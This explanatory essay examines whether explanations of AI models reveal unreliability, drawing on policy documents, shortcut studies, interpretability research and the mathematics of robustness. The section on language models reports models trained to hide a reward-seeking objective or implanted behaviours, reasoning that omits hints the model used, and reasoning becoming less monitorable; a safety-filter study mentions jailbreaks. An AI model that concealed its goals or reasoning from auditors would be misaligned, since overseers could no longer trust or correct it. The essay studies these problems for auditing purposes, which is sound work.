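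The ICO also applies the idea to single decisions. It accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual, but wants it to give assurance that the system operated robustly in that person's case. It's unclear what this would involve. If it means that a small change in the person's data wouldn't have changed the result, the organisation can't truthfully tell everyone that. A lender that requires 600 points will have applicants with 599, who would have passed with one more point, and Hornischer's argument suggests that most useful models have cases like this.

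As an example of explaining accuracy, the ICO's guidance suggests "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives". This is an error. Precision is the share of a model's positive results that are correct, so maximising it reduces false positives. A tumour detector that flags only the most obvious tumours can have perfect precision and still miss most tumours. A hospital that copied the ICO's wording would tell patients it had reduced the risk of missed tumours when it had reduced the risk of false alarms.

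The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) treats the link between explainability and robustness as a research problem. Under a heading that covers interpretability, control and robustness, it says that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It argues that this makes models hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. It proposes that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military technology, lead a research programme on interpretability, control and "adversarial robustness".

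The weak step in the argument is the move from explaining a system's behavior to predicting it. Investigators can often explain a crash that nobody could have predicted, and developers can use a good test set to predict how often a model will err without being able to explain its errors. Better explanations may well help people predict how a system will behave in new conditions, but the drafters give no evidence of this, which is unsurprising because they are requesting funding to study the question.

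The plan also instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk-management framework, which NIST is revising. These changes give NIST no reason to alter what the framework says about explanation.

| Document | Meaning of robustness | Claimed link with explainability | Evidence offered for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamon and colleagues, 2020 | Unbiased, and resilient against edge cases and malicious input; elsewhere, answers that don't change when noise is added | Understanding helps guarantee reliability; explanations help audits and guarantee causal relations | Illustrations and legal guidelines, but no experiments |
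| Kriston and colleagues, 2023 | Includes accuracy and cybersecurity | Explanations can bridge the gap left by physical tests, or at least show whether a vehicle passed for the right reason | Discussion among experts |
| NIST, 2023 | Performance maintained in varied circumstances, with little harm in unexpected ones | Explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit | None cited |
| ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2020 | Reliable and accurate functioning in practice | Explanations should report how the organisation tested robustness | Research on what people want from explanations, which doesn't bear on robustness |
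| US federal government, 2025 | Not defined; the research programme is about resistance to attacks | Unexplained models are hard to predict, so both problems need research | None cited |

### Three claims that experiments can test

"Guarantee" and "intertwined" are too vague to test. Behind them are three narrower claims that researchers can check.

1. Explanations reveal faults. The JRC and NIST both rely on this when they recommend explainability for audits. Researchers can plant a known fault in some models, such as reliance on a hook in an X-ray, and see whether people who receive explanations find it more often than people who receive only test results. They also have to count false alarms, because an auditor who suspects every model will find every fault.

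2. Robust models are easier to explain. None of these documents states this outright, but "intertwined" suggests that the link runs both ways. A model that ignores tiny changes in pixels may have to rely on larger features, such as the shape of a lung, that people can recognise. To test this, researchers can train one model normally and another to resist attacks, and compare how well people predict each model's answers after seeing its explanations.

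3. Explanations are stable enough to rely on. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the explanation is now the robustness target. Suppose a bank refuses two almost identical applicants, and the explanation blames income in one case and age in the other. An auditor who saw only one of them could clear the bank or accuse it of discrimination, depending on which file she opened. Researchers can measure how much an explanation changes when they alter an input slightly and the model's answer stays the same. They then have to check whether the model's reasons changed as well, because if they did, a faithful explanation should change with them.

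## Whether explanations reveal unreliable AI systems

Explanations can reveal a fault that ordinary tests miss when the fault helps the model on the test data. For example, the pneumonia model used hooks at the edges of X-rays. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the images with hooks show pneumonia, compared with 10% of the images without them. A model that looks only for the hooks would be about 90% accurate, even on the test set, because the test images come from the same records. A heat map highlighting the hooks would show the developers this problem before the model was used at a hospital whose images have none.

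Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. According to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to unintended cues in his handler's expression and posture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that Hans couldn't answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Testing him on more sums with the questioner in view would not have revealed that he depended on seeing the questioner.

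### Horses, aeroplanes and X-rays

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looked for the effect in image classifiers. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels of the image:

$$\sum_{p=1}^{d} R_p = f(x)$$

Here f(x) is the model's score for an image x with d pixels, and R_p is the share of the score that LRP assigns to pixel p. In the linear classifier from earlier, with weights 2 and −1, the score of 1.5 for the input (1, 0.5) is the sum of 2 from the first coordinate and −0.5 from the second. A deep network's score can be divided in many ways that add up to the same total, so satisfying the equation doesn't make an explanation faithful.

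The researchers compared two models on a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The heat maps for a neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner of some images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's decision but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

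The neural network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked through its heat maps for all 20 classes of object. They found it only with a program that groups similar heat maps. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make images square, which in aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected its answers. The evidence had been in the heat maps all along, so an auditor who sees nothing wrong in the explanations can't conclude much from that.

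DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays without it from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained models the same way, drawing on 408 positive images from publications and websites and a collection of 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. On X-rays from other hospitals, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the sources defined a positive case don't explain the drop.

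In this study, an ordinary test at new hospitals revealed the fault, and the explanations helped to find its cause. Heat maps often highlighted image edges, shoulders and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that a marker can greatly change the model's output, but not how often this happens.

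Testing at new hospitals can miss some shortcuts, however. Patients' position in the image differed between positive and negative cases in both of the study's datasets, so a model could use position as a shortcut and still do well at the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that such tests are not enough, and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their results support the first conclusion, but the second goes further than the evidence, because the editing experiments confirmed the shortcuts, and a tester can edit images without a heat map. A heat map could still help by revealing markers that the tester would not have thought to check.

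#### Models that others build on

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reported shortcuts in unsupervised models, which learn from data without labels for the final task. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Developers often build many applications on one such model, and each can inherit its shortcuts. The preprint presents its finding as the first of its kind, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such shortcuts in every model it studied for spotting unusual images.

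One of Kauffmann and colleagues' cases is a COVID-19 detector built on a model called PubMedCLIP. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on images from the more varied of its two sources, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative cases. That 40% is a rough figure, because the test set had only 25 negative images from that source. An extension of LRP showed which parts of two images made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. For pairs of positive X-rays, it was text printed on both images. The researchers could see this without knowing each image's source, which a developer would need to know to compare accuracy across sources.

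A factory example comes closest to what policy writers hope for. A model detected defects by comparing photographs of products with photographs of defect-free ones. It had an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 would mean no missed defects and no false alarms. Explanations showed that it relied partly on very fine detail, including in the background. This suggested that it would do worse on smoother images, so the researchers replaced the program that shrinks the photographs with a better one, which smooths them slightly. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. When they added a step that blurs every image before it reaches the model, the score with the new shrinking program was 0.93.

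The explanation pointed to a weakness that the original test data did not reveal, and then to a repair. But the study lacks a comparison with engineers who had no explanations. Some of them might have routinely tried several ways of shrinking an image.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Explanations worked in these cases, but estimating how often they work requires the kind of planted-fault experiment described at the end of the last section.

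Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran an experiment with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that the model learned to associate the tag with that age group. They then added the same signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted a model as defective if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the class with the planted signal, and as sound only if it reassigned fewer than 10% for each of the three signals.

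The study tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces heat maps. Concept activation measures how much a concept the user names, such as "stripes", affects the output. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

Heat maps and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes when the investigator knew what to look for, but struggled with the blur even then. When the investigator did not know what to look for, none of the three methods reliably revealed the signal. Heat maps also gave false alarms, because they highlighted the tag even for models that did not rely on it.

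Adebayo and colleagues simulated an investigator unaware of the tag by comparing the heat maps of a defective model and a sound one on images without the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, three of the four heat-map methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag. By the researchers' rule of thumb this is fairly weak similarity, so the heat maps did differ. But an investigator could see the difference only by comparing against a sound model, and a hospital with a sound model would use that model instead. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful view of some post-hoc methods, but the same limit applies because it also compares explanations from defective and sound models.

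In an experiment from the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Without explanations, the median rating of the defective model was 4 in both groups. In the unwarned group, each kind of explanation lowered it to 3, the middle of the scale. In the warned group, concept activation lowered it to 2, and the other two methods lowered it to 3.

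Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. This may be slightly harsh, since the fall in ratings from 4 to 3 suggests that explanations made people more cautious. For two of the methods, the same group still gave the sound model a 4, so their caution was at least partly selective. However, a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from buying the unreliable model.

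#### Why confirming is easier than finding

An investigator who suspects that the tag affects the model's answers can test this in one experiment, without an explanation, by adding the tag to some images and seeing whether the answers change. If she doesn't suspect the tag, she may choose images that don't contain it, and then a heat map can't highlight it. She also has to recognise the fault when it appears. A bright patch over a tag looks odd, but a heat map that highlights a background because it is blurred looks much like one that highlights a background for any other reason.

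False alarms also matter more in a search. Suppose, for illustration, that a method flags 90% of the features a model wrongly relies on and 5% of harmless ones. If the investigator already thinks there is a 50% chance that the model uses the tag, a flag raises that probability to about 95%. If she instead checks 1,000 features, only one of which is a real fault, she can expect about 50 false alarms, and any particular flag has less than a 2% chance of being right.

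Explanations are more useful for raising suspicions about a model than for confirming them, and how useful they are depends on how hard the suspicions are to check. Fifty false alarms are tolerable if each takes a minute to check by editing an image, but much worse if each needs a clinical trial. The source tags on the horse images were easy to check because they appeared in many images, always looked like text to a person, and took a moment to cut out.

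### Looking inside language models

A heat map over the words of a prompt reveals little about the long chain of calculations in a language model. Many researchers therefore study the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while it processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something people can name, such as "question mark" or "legal language".

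Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested such tools in a 2025 exercise. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score well with the programs that rate answers during training, even when those ratings are wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had access to the model's internal parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find it.

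The successful teams had both the training data and access to the model's internals, so their success can't be credited to explanation alone. Marks, one of the researchers behind the exercise, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to sparse autoencoders. Such a search doesn't require understanding the model's internals. The exercise is therefore better evidence for giving auditors the training data than for giving them explanations.

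*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 language models. The researchers implanted a hidden behaviour in each model and trained it not to disclose it. An AI agent, rather than human teams, then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that reveal a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and collect the answers, especially those that used other models to write many varied prompts. Some tools that did well on their own didn't help the agent, so showing that a tool detects a fault doesn't establish that an investigator will find more faults with it.

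These results count against the claim that explanations expose what tests miss, since a large set of varied prompts is a test. However, the results depend on the kind of fault. Models that had learned their behaviour from artificial documents were easier for the agent to audit than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour. Faults that arise by accident in ordinary training may differ from both.

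#### Sparse autoencoders under distribution shift

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could help a safety filter work under distribution shift. The filter used a language model's activations to detect harmful requests. The researchers trained it on requests disguised with certain jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, and then tested it on other jailbreaks and datasets. The training set had 4,046 examples and the shifted test set had 3,850.

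They expected a filter built from a few understandable features to do better after the shift, because it would have less opportunity to pick up spurious ones. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the activations at once and provides no explanation. The probe scored above 0.999 on the shifted test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A filter with only one feature couldn't fit the training data. Filters with about 20 features did well on ordinary test data but, contrary to the prediction, distinctly worse after the shift.

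Sparse autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. While inspecting the best-performing features, they found one that responded to question marks. They realised that only the harmless examples contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions, so a filter could have scored well by checking for a question mark. They removed this and similar differences from the data before the comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the discovery.

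Sparse autoencoders may not be necessary even for this success. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for spurious correlations and poor-quality data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a good alternative.

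Marks objects that Smith and colleagues' experiment did not test the value of understanding, because their filter selected features automatically and nobody used judgement to reject irrelevant ones. He thinks a fairer test would let people do that. His objection is a good reason not to apply the result to explanation in general. It is less persuasive as a defence of sparse autoencoders, because people had already used them to clean the data and the linear probe still did better.

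In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The share may be higher or lower for real language models. But if a method misses most features, an auditor who finds no sign of a fault can't tell whether the model is sound or the method missed the relevant feature.

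#### Searching and then checking

Two other 2026 projects automate the search for shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for patterns in a text classifier's training data that predict the answer, then runs a causal test of whether the model uses each one. It was applied to two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The program rediscovered two known shortcuts, reliance on words the sentences share and reliance on negations such as "not". The causal test confirmed that BERT used 9 of 10 candidate patterns, but RoBERTa only 6. A pattern's presence in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned it. Using the results to correct the models raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test set where relying on shared words leads to wrong answers.

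*SPELUNKA* (2026) does something similar for models that match images with text. One program describes images in words, and a language model uses the descriptions to propose associations that nobody had anticipated. The search needs neither labelled subgroups nor a person to inspect the images. It was often better than the methods it was compared with at identifying the features that predict which images a model retrieves. But it can only propose features that the descriptions mention. If the program described an X-ray as "a chest X-ray" without mentioning the marker in the corner, the search would miss the fault that DeGrave and colleagues found.

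### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is a convenient explanation because anyone can read it, but it may not be faithful. To measure faithfulness, researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model answers C only when the hint is present, the hint influenced it. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

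In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in about 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may not apply to their successors.

Even a rate of 25% would be useful if each disclosure were independent of the others, because an auditor who read ten affected answers would have a 94% chance of seeing the hint mentioned at least once. But a model's explanations may regularly include one kind of influence and always omit another, and reading more answers wouldn't reveal the omitted kind. As with heat maps, a suspicious passage is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

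Newer models don't necessarily make this easier. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that people or programs reading it are less able to tell what the model is doing. Auditors therefore can't assume that a method of checking written reasoning will still work as well on the next model.

### Whether a feature is causally relevant

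Hamon and colleagues confuse two questions about cause when they claim that a sound explanation "guarantees" causal correlations. The first is whether a feature causes the model's answer, which researchers can settle by changing only that feature, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. Pfungst's discovery about Hans likewise depended on what happened when the horse couldn't see the questioner.

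The other question is whether the feature has a real connection with what the model is supposed to detect, which no experiment on the model can answer. DeGrave and colleagues were suspicious of heat maps that highlighted the diaphragm because they knew radiologists don't routinely look there for COVID-19. Someone without that knowledge might have taken the same heat maps for a medical discovery. Adebayo and colleagues planted the spurious signals in their own experiments, but they accept that judging whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject.

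Experts can also find it hard to judge whether a model's reliance on a feature is a fault. If men in some region catch COVID-19 more often than women, a model that infers a patient's sex from an X-ray can use that to predict the disease, and it may keep working at other hospitals in the region. But its prediction isn't based on any sign of COVID-19 in the patient's lungs. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the doctor wants an estimate of risk or a reading of the image.

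A heat map over the lungs doesn't prove that a model is sound either. It shows which part of the image the model relied on, but not which feature of that part. If the COVID-19 images came from a scanner that makes lungs look slightly brighter, the heat map of a model that relied on the brightness would still highlight the lungs, as a radiologist would hope.

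## How explanations and robustness are related mathematically

Many heat maps start from the input gradient, which measures how fast a model's output changes as each input changes. For a score f(x) with d inputs, the gradient is a list of d slopes:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

The small linear classifier from earlier, with weights 2 and −1, has the gradient (2, −1) at every input. These two numbers explain its decisions, because they show that the first coordinate matters twice as much as the second and pushes the score the other way. They also determine how far an input can safely move. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, give the straight-line distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different answer from a linear classifier:

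$$\rho(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

For the input (1, 0.5) this is 1.5/√5, or about 0.67, as before.

Most deep image classifiers are exactly linear within a small region around each input, but the gradient changes abruptly at the region's edge. The formula is therefore exact only if the region extends as far as the nearest decision boundary, and usually it doesn't. Suppose a score starts at 1.5 and the decision changes when it reaches 0. If the score falls by 1 per unit for the first 0.1 units that the input moves, and by 5 per unit after that, the formula gives a safe distance of 1.5, but the real one is 0.38.

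In practice the estimate is often better than this. Etmann and colleagues compared it with the distances at which a strong attack succeeded on 1,000 images, and found a close correlation even for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The gradient is therefore useful for comparing models, but it doesn't certify any single decision, because the estimate can still be wrong for individual images.

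### Adversarial training and clearer gradients

Attackers use gradients too. A common attack moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this while staying within the permitted distance. Adversarial training builds such attacks into the training procedure:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(X+\delta),Y)\Big]$$

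For each training example, the program searches for the permitted change δ that increases the loss the most. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the changed example. Here the worst-case loss from earlier is the training objective rather than a test.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses artificial data to show why a model trained this way relies on different features. One feature is always +1 or −1 and gives the right answer 95% of the time. Each of the many other features is only weakly related to the answer, but their average is almost always right. With 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.03 towards the right answer and with added random noise that has a standard deviation of 1, the average is right about 99.9% of the time. An opponent who moves every feature by 0.06 reverses the shift, which makes the average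 wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same move makes no real difference to the first feature, because 0.06 is small compared with the gap between +1 and −1.

On such data, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy provably has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training makes a linear classifier drop the weak features, which leaves it with 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

They also compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits and photographs. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other details that people notice. Their explanation is that people ignore the small changes used in training, so a model that also learns to ignore them becomes more like human vision. They call these experiments "only exploratory".

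Adversarial training produces a different model; it does not improve explanations of the original one. An ordinary network's noisy gradient accurately shows what the network responds to. The adversarially trained model's behaviour looks less strange when plotted, but the model may be less accurate.

Etmann and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They trained a series of increasingly robust models by penalising large gradients, and calculated how closely each gradient resembled the image:

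$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

For a linear model whose score is just a weighted sum, this alignment equals the safe distance. For example, the inputs (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) are equally long, but the second points in the same direction as the weights, so its safe distance is 1.12, compared with 0.67 for the first.

Across ImageNet models, median alignment rose with median robustness. Across individual images, the two were strongly correlated for handwritten digits but showed no visible correlation for ImageNet photographs. A radiologist who sees an unusually clear heat map therefore can't infer that the diagnosis for that X-ray is robust.

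A gradient that resembles the image is not necessarily easy to understand. People may find it meaningful just because they recognise an object in it, such as a dog. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about robust models being closer to human vision rest mostly on visualisations. Neither Tsipras's group nor Etmann's reports testing whether a robust model's explanations help people predict its answers more accurately.

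Later work found that the relation runs in both directions but has limits. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have gradients that match human perception, and the classifiers became more resistant to attack. But *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that the match is best at an intermediate level of robustness. At the extreme, a model that no change to its input can affect gives every input the same answer, so its gradient is zero and its heat map is blank.

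### Features that share space

Two recent papers look for a common cause of adversarial weakness and opacity in the way networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and h is the network's internal list of numbers. The network's reading of feature j is then

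$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. For illustration, suppose 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05. An ordinary input might fully activate two of them, which adds 0.1 to the reading. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.2 adds 1, as much as the target feature would add if it were fully present.

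*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. The networks generally became more vulnerable as they stored more features, though vulnerability dipped once, when they stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features. This would explain why robust models seem easier to interpret, since a unit that isn't shared can stand for a single concept.

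Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker. Nobody knows how to control superposition in such a network, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis could think of no reason for this other than less superposition, but a network that ignores fine detail might have more regular activations, which would be easier to reconstruct however it stores its features.

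Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the feature directions in a small artificial network to predict which change to the input should do the most damage, then compared the prediction with an ordinary attack. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was 0.97 for six classes represented in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored about zero. Attacks made for one network worked on another 5% of the time when the two networks' features were arranged differently, and 98% of the time when the arrangements were nearly the same.

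Here, understanding a mechanism helped people predict failures, as Hamon and colleagues hoped, but the prediction was this precise only in artificial networks whose features the researchers knew in advance. Image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer showed the expected pattern of attacks, but the researchers had no exact formula for the right answer in those models.

Stevinson and colleagues also say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial weakness. For example, the earlier linear classifier with 10,000 pixels computes a single score, so no features overlap, yet changing each pixel by 0.015 can make it misclassify an image.

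### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Logic provides an exact link between explanations and robustness. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has either collateral or both income and a good repayment history. An applicant with income and a good repayment history but no collateral is approved, and we want to know why.

A sufficient reason, also called an "abductive explanation", is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other values are. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values we can change to reverse the decision while keeping the other values fixed. Both kinds of set are minimal, meaning that they stop being reasons if we remove any feature, but another reason for the same decision may have fewer features.

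The only sufficient reason for the applicant's approval is {income, history}. With both, the bank approves the loan regardless of collateral, but income alone does not guarantee approval because the bank would refuse her without a good history. There are two contrastive reasons, {income} and {history}, because losing either one would reverse the decision.

We can calculate each kind of reason from the other. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive reason. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive reason could change and reverse the decision. The smallest set that includes a feature from each of {income} and {history} is {income, history}. Likewise, a contrastive reason must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason, because any sufficient reason it missed would still guarantee the decision. The smallest sets that include a feature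 from {income, history} are {income} and {history}.

A second applicant also has collateral, so her sufficient reasons are {income, history} and {collateral}. A contrastive reason must include something from each, so the possibilities are {income, collateral} and {history, collateral}. Reversing her approval therefore takes two changes, while reversing the first applicant's takes only one. The size of the smallest contrastive reason measures robustness because it is the minimum number of values that must change to reverse the decision.

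*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) credits this relation between the two kinds of reason to Ignatiev and others, who adapted it from older work on diagnosing faults. The paper extends the relation to models with numerical inputs by considering only changes within a distance ε. The table applies the paper's definitions to the small linear classifier at the input (1, 0.5), where the score is 1.5 and each coordinate can move by up to ε.

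| ε | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | The empty set | None |
| 0.6 | {first}, {second} | {first, second} |
| 0.8 | {first} | {first} |
| 1.6 | {first, second} | {first}, {second} |

At 0.4, the score can fall by at most 1.2, so the decision is robust and neither coordinate has to stay fixed. At 0.6, an opponent can reverse the decision only by moving both coordinates, so fixing either one protects it. At 0.8, moving the first coordinate is enough to reverse the decision, so that coordinate has to stay fixed. At 1.6, moving either coordinate is enough, so both have to stay fixed.

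A decision is robust within ε exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason. If the decision isn't robust, an adversarial example exists, and the features that distinguish it from the original input include a contrastive reason. The table also shows that a sufficient reason for a numerical model is incomplete without its ε, just as a safe distance is incomplete without a way of measuring distance.

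### How robustness queries produce explanations

Huang and Marques-Silva show that a tool for checking robustness can also find sufficient reasons, with one query per feature:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Release one feature and ask the tool whether any permitted change to the released features reverses the decision.
3. If so, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free.
4. Repeat this for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

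For the first loan applicant, releasing collateral makes no difference, so it stays free. Releasing income or history could reverse the decision, so the procedure fixes them again and returns {income, history}.

For the second applicant, the result depends on the order in which we release the features. Releasing collateral first gives {income, history}, while releasing income and history first gives {collateral}. Both are correct, so a bank could choose the order that leaves out a criterion it wants to draw attention away from. An auditor should ask for all the sufficient reasons, or at least find out who chose the order.

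The tool has to be able to prove that no damaging change exists. An ordinary attack can miss such a change, and the procedure might then leave an important feature free. If the tool runs out of time, the safe choice is to treat the feature as important. The resulting explanation still guarantees the decision, but it may contain unnecessary features.

This procedure requires a working robustness check to produce an explanation, and may have to run the check once for every feature. Policy reports recommend the reverse, using explanations to check robustness.

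#### What limits scale

The earliest methods handled only very small networks. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva described their program in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) as a proof of concept, and Huang and Marques-Silva put the limit of such methods at about 20 processing units. The latter two computed explanations for networks with 300 units, designed to avoid aircraft collisions, by restricting the distance and using an existing robustness tool. These networks are many orders of magnitude smaller than modern language models and have only five inputs, so each explanation took five queries. The researchers allowed up to 80 minutes per query, and queries took longer when ε was larger.

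Sufficient reasons are hard to check partly because the decision has to hold for every combination of the free features' values. With 50 free yes-or-no features, there are about a quadrillion combinations. Finding the shortest sufficient reason also requires searching over possible sets of features. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (2026) cites results that place such problems as high as the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy", which computer scientists believe is harder than the class NP. These are worst-case results, and the problems are much easier for some simple models.

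Sufficient reasons can also be too long to be useful. *FAME* (2026), a recent paper on explaining neural networks in this way, points out that the set of all features is always sufficient, so only concise explanations are of much use. But some decisions have no concise sufficient reason. In the earlier example of the 10,000-pixel classifier with a score of 1.5, if each pixel can move by 0.03, we have to fix at least 5,001 pixels to guarantee the decision. Any 5,001 will do, so the explanation is exact but uninformative.

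*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) accepts that exact explanations can be too long for people to understand and that finding the smallest ones isn't realistic. One response is to require only that the fixed features make the decision very likely. This can shorten an explanation, but the decision is no longer guaranteed to hold against an opponent, who can search for the unlikely combinations of other feature values that reverse it.

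### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A contrastive reason says which features to change. A counterfactual explanation also says what to change them to. In *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (2022), Freiesleben, who also co-wrote the analysis of robustness with Grote, describes a model that predicts strokes. A patient with a high predicted risk might learn that the prediction would have been "no stroke" if her body-mass index had been 27 instead of 33. To find such an explanation, a program looks for an input x′ that is close to the original x and gets the desired answer y*:

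$$x^{c} \in \arg\min_{x'} \; \big[\, d(x,x') + d'(f(x'),y^{*}) \,\big]$$

Here d measures the distance between inputs, and d′ the distance between answers. An attacker solves almost the same problem, looking for an x′ within distance ε of x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example is a counterfactual explanation that changes a model's prediction but not what the model is meant to predict. For example, a model might predict a patient's risk from inputs that include her weight. If she loses weight, the prediction changes and her real risk may fall as well. If she only reports a lower weight, the prediction changes by the same amount, but her real risk stays the same. Searching the model cannot distinguish good advice from an attack, because the model receives the same numbers in both cases and the difference depends on what happened outside it.

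People's purposes matter too. A counterfactual explanation could help the patient, who wants to know how to lower her risk, but worry an insurer that uses the model to set premiums and wants to be sure that customers can't manipulate it. Freiesleben and his co-authors recommend that advice based on a model should help people improve their real situation instead of gaming the prediction. Such advice requires causal knowledge that the model may not have, such as whether losing weight lowers the risk of a stroke or only tends to go with other habits that lower it.

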